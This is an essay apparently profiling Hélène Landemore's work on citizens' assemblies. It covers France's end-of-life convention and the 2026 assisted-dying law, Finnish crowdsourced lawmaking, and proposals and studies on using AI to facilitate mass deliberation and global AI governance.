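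In the end, 76% voted to legalise some form of assisted dying under strict conditions, and 92% approved the final report. If the same people took part in both votes, at least two-thirds of those who opposed legalisation still approved a report that recorded the majority's support for it. The report gave both sides equal space, and a leading opponent thanked the majority for that in the last session.

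#### How much power the members had

After the climate convention, the authorities were careful not to promise too much, and Landemore thinks they overcorrected. On the first weekend, one speaker after another told the members they were only one voice among many and had no right to decide. Yaël Braun-Pivet, the president of the National Assembly, grew frustrated with their questions and told them they did not represent the French people. Thierry Beaudet, CESE's president, replied that the members were more diverse than any elected body. Landemore told Democracy Technologies that officials repeated the message so often that it "felt like a democratic regression".

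Braun-Pivet and Beaudet used the word "represent" in different senses. Braun-Pivet meant that voters had authorised her colleagues to act for them, and Beaudet meant that the members resembled the population. Landemore's theory depends on resemblance being enough for making law. The convention did not test this, because it could only advise.

She had expected it to have very little influence, but changed her mind when the government drew on its report. In their note, she and Ehsassi conclude that an advisory assembly can still matter if there is "political will". This conclusion is more modest than the one in her books, where assemblies hold power themselves, and it leaves the politicians who called an assembly to decide what happens to its work.

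#### What she and Ehsassi would change

The note is quite critical of the organisers, including the governance committee on which Landemore sat. The committee's president, a senior CESE employee, wrote the welcome speech without consulting the other 13 members, even though they had asked to be involved, and CESE controlled communication with the press. Ehsassi and Landemore recommend an independent president, or two co-presidents, one of them from outside, and fewer CESE staff.

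They also describe a struggle over how much members could shape their own convention. A majority of the committee first voted to keep members out of the debriefing meetings, which the climate convention had allowed its members to attend. Later, about 40 members argued in a signed statement that they were better placed than the organisers to speak for the convention at press conferences. The committee gave way, and eventually chose the speakers by lot from the whole membership after some members complained that the same volunteers kept appearing.

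The "small groups" had 10 to 30 people, and some members said facilitators let the same people dominate or did not accurately record what members said. Ehsassi and Landemore recommend groups of about five. They also think the convention voted too often and too early, sometimes on badly worded questions. They regret that it had little connection with the wider public, partly because the organisers decided against an online platform for outside contributions.

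The four guarantors published their own assessment the next year, *Five lessons from the College of Guarantors of the French Citizens' Convention* (Reuchamps, Reber and colleagues, 2024). Ehsassi is an author of both this paper and the earlier note, so their agreement on voting and public outreach is not independent confirmation. But the guarantors raise problems that the note does not. They found the report, with its 19 models of assisted dying, so complex that it could obscure the path to a decision. They also found a flaw in a measure meant to protect the minority. It let opponents vote against assisted dying even on ballots about its detailed conditions. This made the results hard to interpret, and opponents may never have considered which safeguards they would want if parliament legalised it anyway.

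The two accounts also describe discontented members differently. The guarantors write that a small minority was not committed to deliberation and approached sceptical journalists to undermine the convention. Some of these members said the organisers were manipulating them or not listening. Ehsassi and Landemore report similar complaints about being ignored, but attribute at least some of them to poor facilitation. Both accounts come from insiders, and an outside researcher would need to interview the dissenters to determine how many were trying to undermine the convention and how many had a fair grievance.

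### The assisted-dying law

The government's first bill, in 2024, only partly followed the convention's recommendations. Macron recalled the members for an extra weekend to explain the differences. Landemore noted that the bill avoided the term "assisted suicide", which the citizens had used openly, and did not follow their recommendations on access for minors. The dissolution of the National Assembly then interrupted work on the bill, and after the election parliament took up palliative care and assisted dying separately, as Mehr Demokratie's *France legalises assisted dying following a citizens' assembly* (2026) recounts.

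The legal scholar Martine Lombard (2026) writes in *Lois sur la fin de vie* that the palliative-care law of 26 May 2026 passed almost unanimously. The assisted-dying bill was much more divisive. The National Assembly gave it final approval on 15 July by 291 votes to 241, and the Constitutional Council upheld it on 14 August with three reservations, one of which allows some private institutions to refuse to host the procedure.

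Patients must be adults who are French or settled residents, with a serious and incurable illness that threatens their life and has reached an advanced or terminal stage. Their suffering must resist treatment or be unbearable to them, and they must be able to express a free and informed choice. They take the drug themselves unless they are physically unable to, in which case a doctor or nurse may administer it (AP-HP, *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026*, 2026).

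As of early December 2026, patients cannot yet use the law because the government has not issued the decrees needed to apply it. In November, the health minister, Stéphanie Rist, said the decrees would appear in January 2027 and the law would apply from that month, according to Blick's *La loi française sur l'aide à mourir entrera en vigueur en janvier* (2026). Robillard (2026) reports in *Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir* that a draft decree now covers the procedure from the first request to the review after death.

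The law is the best evidence so far that a French convention can lead to legislation, but it is hard to know how much the convention contributed. Before its members first met, most of the public already wanted reform, Macron had promised a debate, and the national ethics committee had published an opinion on the subject in 2022. The vote supports Landemore's claim that lotteries can mirror public opinion better than elections do. About 55% of the deputies who voted for or against the law supported it, compared with 76% in the convention and 87% of the public in a January 2026 poll on letting people choose assisted dying.

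None of this has persuaded the French critics of sortition. Jean-Éric Schoettl, a former secretary-general of the Constitutional Council, groups citizens' conventions with proportional representation and citizen-initiated referendums as false cures for France's democratic crisis. In *Proportionnelle, RIC, tirage au sort* (2026), he argues that such reforms could deepen political fragmentation and leave the state less able to act, when France needs a renewed sense of the nation and the common interest. The end-of-life convention complicates his argument, because its members found common ground on a morally divisive issue and parliament went on to legislate. But parliament kept the final say. France has never let an assembly chosen by lot make national law, so his worry about what would happen if it did remains untested.

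## How she came to work on AI and democracy

Each of the French conventions had fewer than 200 members. Landemore came to AI through work on much larger consultations, in which a government asks the whole public for ideas and then has to make sense of thousands of replies. She began this work in Finland in 2013.

### Finland's off-road traffic law

The Finnish environment ministry and a parliamentary committee wanted the public's help with a new law on off-road traffic, covering matters such as where people may drive snowmobiles and how to compensate landowners. Landemore advised the government on crowdsourcing, or inviting anyone to contribute online, and studied the results with Tanja Aitamurto, David Lee and Ashish Goel. People described problems with the existing law, then proposed solutions, then evaluated the proposals.

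*Seven lessons from the crowdsourced law reform in Finland* (Aitamurto, Landemore and colleagues, 2013) reports that only 20 of 4,000 comments had to be removed and that participants corrected one another's misreadings of the law. Hearing the other side did not change people's opinions, but it helped them understand their opponents. *Crowdsourced Deliberation* (Aitamurto and Landemore, 2016) later argued that these exchanges met the classical definition of democratic deliberation, even though participants were self-selected and wrote at different times.

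Somebody still had to rank hundreds of proposals. One fair method is the Borda rule, under which each person ranks all m ideas and gives m − 1 points to the first, m − 2 to the second and so on down to zero. But few people will rank 100 ideas. Lee, Goel and colleagues (2014), in *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies*, a paper Landemore co-wrote, offered a shortcut. The algorithm picks a participant and two ideas at random, asks which idea is better, gives the winner a point and repeats. An idea's Borda points from one person equal the number of ideas it beats in that person's ranking, so ideas with high Borda scores also win more of the random contests. The number of comparisons needed is

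N = O((m/ε²) · ln(m/δ))

where ε is the error the organisers will accept and δ is the chance of missing that target. With ε at 0.05, the result is one that the full rankings would have given if at most 5% of the comparisons involving each idea had gone the other way. The total grows only slightly faster than the number of ideas, and the whole crowd shares the work.

In Finland, 308 people ranked ideas on 41 topics by making 72,003 comparisons. From these the researchers estimated that 1,000 people could rank 100 ideas with about 19 comparisons each at a 5% error, or 8 each at 10%. That is far fewer than the 4,950 possible pairs among 100 ideas, but no Finnish topic had more than 15 ideas, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. The study also found evidence against star ratings, because people gave an idea a single star 41% of the time when they had just given one star to the previous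 idea, compared with 22% when they had just given five.

The algorithm could only rank the preferences of the people who took part. More than 90% of the evaluators were men, and recreational snowmobile riders from the north were heavily over-represented. Another algorithm, which groups people by their answers, found a minority cluster that aligned with women and with supporters of landowners' rights, but it also could not include the views of people who had not taken part.

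### From Stanford to Oxford

Between May 2017 and December 2018, Landemore organised three workshops at Stanford on digital technology and democratic theory with Rob Reich and Lucy Bernholz. In spring 2022 she was a visiting professor at Oxford, where she is now a research fellow at the Institute for Ethics in AI. According to her website, she and the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas received a $1 million grant that year from the foundation of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, for a project on "AI in a culture of human rights and democracy".

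She drafted her main paper on the subject, "Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?", in 2022 and published it as a book chapter in 2024.

### The trade-off between deliberation and numbers

Deliberative democrats want to include everybody, but Landemore thinks that people can no longer exchange reasons effectively once a group reaches somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred. James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who invented the deliberative poll, accepts this limit and works with small random samples. Lafont rejects it and insists that democratisation requires mass participation.

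In the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's model of democracy, parliaments, courts and agencies deliberate under rules, while everybody else talks freely in newspapers, cafés and associations. The media and parties carry the public's concerns to the institutions. Landemore doubts that unregulated talk will produce a fair agenda, because it leaves some people out and favours those who already have power. In her view, the gap between what the public wants and what institutions do eventually leads to revolts such as the Yellow Vests. She proposes adding a layer between the public and lawmakers, where far more people than a parliament could hold would take part in organised deliberation and set the lawmakers' agenda. She sees the Great National Debate as a crude first attempt at this.

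In 2009 the communication scholar Martin Hilbert proposed an easier solution, in which citizens would write down their political views and an AI would combine them into a programme for politicians to carry out. Landemore agrees that this would give a far better picture of public opinion than a poll, but she rejects it as a way of making law. The AI would collect the opinions people had before they heard anybody else's. Citizens would never have to exchange reasons, and for a deliberative democrat the law's authority comes from that exchange. She allows only that the AI's summary could be a starting point for deliberation.

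### Two designs and a threshold

Landemore considers two ways of getting closer to deliberation that includes everyone. Cyril Velikanov, a retired Russian engineer, devised the first, Mass Online Deliberation. Perhaps hundreds of thousands of people share one online space, where algorithms sort their proposals into clusters and select participants at random to moderate and evaluate them. Landemore would have AI do more of this work and leave people to judge the proposals. She worries that in such a large crowd most people would scroll rather than argue, and that volunteers would be unrepresentative, as they were in Finland.

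She prefers the second design, many assemblies drawn by lot. To include all 67 million people in France, she imagines 670,000 assemblies of 100, whose members move to new assemblies after each round until everybody has talked to everybody else. She calls this too time-consuming. Each person can meet at most 99 others per round, so the process would take at least 677,000 rounds, or about 13,000 years at one round a week.

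She therefore suggests that 10 to 15% of the population might be enough, since referendums can be legitimate with a turnout of about half and deliberating is much harder work than voting. Ten percent of 67 million people is 6.7 million, or 67,000 assemblies of 100, and 15% is about 10 million, or 100,500 assemblies. At the end-of-life convention's cost of roughly €27,000 per member, even the lower figure would come to about €180 billion, so the meetings would have to be much shorter, or online.

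Landemore admits the percentage is somewhat arbitrary. She suggests that a better test would be whether the assemblies had heard a wide enough range of views, but that test could undermine the case for large numbers. If new arguments stopped appearing after 50 assemblies, the other 66,950 would add nothing to the range. Her answer is that a few hundred people deliberating while millions watch cannot satisfy critics like Lafont. But even with 6.7 million people taking part, 60 million would still have to accept conclusions they did not help reach. They would be more likely to know a participant, which might help, though she does not make that argument.

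Landemore wants AI to help with facilitation because nobody could staff such a system with people alone. If 6.7 million people met at once in groups of eight, they would need more than 800,000 facilitators. AI could do some of this work by sharing out speaking time and keeping the discussion moving. It could also translate, check facts and group similar arguments so that people can take them in. People already do these jobs, but she suggests that AI could go beyond them by detecting when a discussion has begun to repeat itself, showing a group where its members disagree, and carrying promising ideas from one assembly to another.

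The last suggestion would weaken Landemore's reply to Schnapper, who thinks an assembly's result depends on chance. She had argued that separate assemblies tend to reach similar conclusions, but if an AI spreads ideas among them, their agreement is no longer evidence that they would do so independently. Landemore concedes that it may be better to keep assemblies independent up to a point. She also worries that the AI could spread popular but hateful ideas, and proposes an ethics committee to review doubtful ones.

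### What newer studies have found

When Landemore wrote her draft, researchers at Google DeepMind were already working on the Habermas Machine, an AI that builds consensus from written opinions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts candidate statements for the group, another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Members then criticise the winning statement and the system revises it.

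The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share preferring the AI at just over 56%, a modest margin. Groups in the original study also ended up less divided than they began.

This is more than the aggregation Landemore rejected, because people can respond to the text and change it. But they write to the AI, not to one another. Each round took about 15 minutes, and groups of four or five heard no experts, even in a version designed to resemble a citizens' assembly, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026). By comparison, the French end-of-life convention lasted 27 days. The study shows that AI can draft a good compromise for five people, but it did not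 test deliberation among thousands.

The evidence on facilitation is closer to what Landemore had in mind. Her paper mentions "Alice", a simple automated moderator from Stanford that worked more like a smart clock than an intelligent person. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people have used the Stanford platform. It describes a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person or by ordinary video call, both with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. The platform's developers are describing their own product, and similar shifts of opinion do not prove that the discussions were equally good.

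*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment, in which groups of three decided how to divide money among charities. Participants' average rating for feeling heard was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either of two AI methods. In *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI* (2023), Landemore claimed only that AI facilitators would be much cheaper than human ones and said there was no proof that they were better, which still looks right.

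Cheap facilitation does not reduce the time participants have to give. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that with any AI mediator, people still have to read, write and come back. If 6.7 million people each gave a day and a half, the total would be about 10 million days. Gelauff and colleagues say they have been unable to reproduce online the camaraderie that forms over meals and coffee breaks. This matters to Landemore because she thinks a group has to form a civic bond before it can reason well. She is more hopeful than they are that this can happen online, and told Democracy Technologies that many participants in a large online deliberation run by Meta had asked for one another's email addresses.

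The use of AI may also discourage people from taking part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey of 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a deliberation, three randomly assigned to AI and three to humans, and rated their interest in taking part and the deliberation's quality. When AI did the task, interest was 0.30 points lower and quality ratings were 0.29 points lower. These are small effects, about 0.15 and 0.22 of a standard deviation. People particularly disliked having AI summarise and organise arguments, which is among the tasks Landemore most wants it to do, but they did not mind AI fact-checking.

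The respondents had only imagined AI-run deliberation, and those who try it may come to like it, as many did with the Habermas Machine. But people decide whether to accept an invitation before they have tried it. Respondents who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no reluctance, while those who saw large risks showed more. An AI-run assembly could therefore end up with too many AI enthusiasts, which would be especially awkward if its subject were AI.

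### Advising OpenAI

In May 2023 OpenAI announced Democratic Inputs to AI, and Landemore joined its academic advisers. The company gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of consulting the public. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries had applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

One team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike supported. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, so a company that consulted the public only once could soon be following outdated instructions. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, a bias one would expect from the German survey.

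In January 2024 OpenAI said it would form a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for feeding public input into its models. The team had two members when VentureBeat interviewed them that month, and one acknowledged that many would call the goal a "moonshot".

Landemore was soon disillusioned. She told Democracy Technologies that the people running such projects meant well, but that their companies' incentives were "completely misaligned with the common good" and that trusting them to do this was "kind of a joke". She thought a platform for public deliberation would need public money. In March 2026 she told PKU Financial Review, a finance journal at Peking University, that OpenAI's programme had been "very small and never went anywhere".

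The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks the programme was flawed from the start. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, he points out that OpenAI said in its call for proposals that the experiments were not intended to be binding, "at least for now". OpenAI asked how a chatbot should treat public figures or disputed views, which companies would be glad to have somebody else decide, but not who should approve the release of a new model or who should get the money. A sample of the public that OpenAI convenes has no authority from other citizens and does not answer to them. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025), who reviewed the ten projects and interviewed some of the teams, suggest that better forms of participation may have to come from outside the technology industry.

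### A tool for searching the end-of-life debates

Landemore has been more comfortable with a French project connected to the assemblies she knows. The civic-technology organisation Make.org built Panoramic, an AI tool that answers questions about the end-of-life convention. It finds 30 to 50 relevant passages in the recordings and the final report, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Landemore also sits on a committee overseeing related research into bias in AI used for democratic purposes.

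She told Democracy Technologies that the tool was good for transparency, because outsiders could check which experts had spoken and what they had said. She thought it could be especially useful before a referendum, when millions of voters would want reliable information. That would partly answer Lafont, since voters could look up the arguments that had changed the members' minds.

Landemore complained that for now it mostly repeats the experts. The organisers filmed the plenary sessions, where the experts spoke, but as far as she knew they did not record the small groups, where the citizens talked to one another. She asked whether Make.org could publish anonymous transcripts. David Mas of Make.org replied that members call each other by name and have recognisable ways of speaking, so he preferred anonymous summaries. But an AI summary of the citizens' reasoning is harder for the public to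 check than a transcript.

### The plan for a global consultation

In August 2026 Landemore set out her most ambitious proposal in Noema magazine, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She was responding to a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers that called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act on AI. It left out the public. She would prefer to begin with in-person assemblies around the world, but thinks there may not be time, so her plan starts with the fastest method and adds slower ones:

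1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want from AI and what it should never do. Within months, AI models turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI, with regional differences shown.
2. People deliberate with one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, ideally with referendums, and a global citizens' assembly then approves, amends or replaces the text.

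Landemore had called trusting the companies a joke, but she now wants to start with them. Her reason is practical. No government can reach a billion people in a week, while ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June. She had also joined an effort to organise a global deliberation on AI, but it failed to find funding. She points to earlier exercises as evidence that the plan could work. In 2023, for example, Anthropic trained a model on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans, and it was less biased in some respects than the company's standard model.

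The first step is close to the aggregation she rejected in 2022, because people would answer a chatbot without hearing one another. It still fits her theory because she treats the result as a draft for later deliberation. But if the later steps never happen, companies could claim public backing for a text that nobody has debated. Consulting people through chatbots would also miss many of those who avoid AI, whose views on what it should never do matter a great deal.

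Landemore accepts that the participants would be unrepresentative and that the models could distort their answers. She cites an investigation by The Economist which found that the answers of 25 leading models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. She suggests that using several models might expose some of the distortion, but a few companies would still control them all. She defends the proposal by pointing out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. Those corrections took more than a century in some countries, but she wants to start with chatbots because she thinks the world may not have even a few years.

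The constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke even though no court can enforce it. She adds that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips. But the constitution is supposed to restrain the same countries and companies that would have to agree to impose those penalties, because they control the research and the chips.

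Farrell's wider criticism also applies here. He and Hahrie Han argue that the debate about AI and democracy concentrates on representative samples and polite discussion, and neglects the struggle over power and resources that makes up most of democratic politics. Landemore does ask governments to fund the assemblies and commit to acting on the results, which would give them more force than OpenAI's experiments had. But her plan gives no particular role to parties and unions, although organised groups like these often make governments keep such commitments. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, argues that AI can already support dialogue among tens of thousands of people, but that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern it well.
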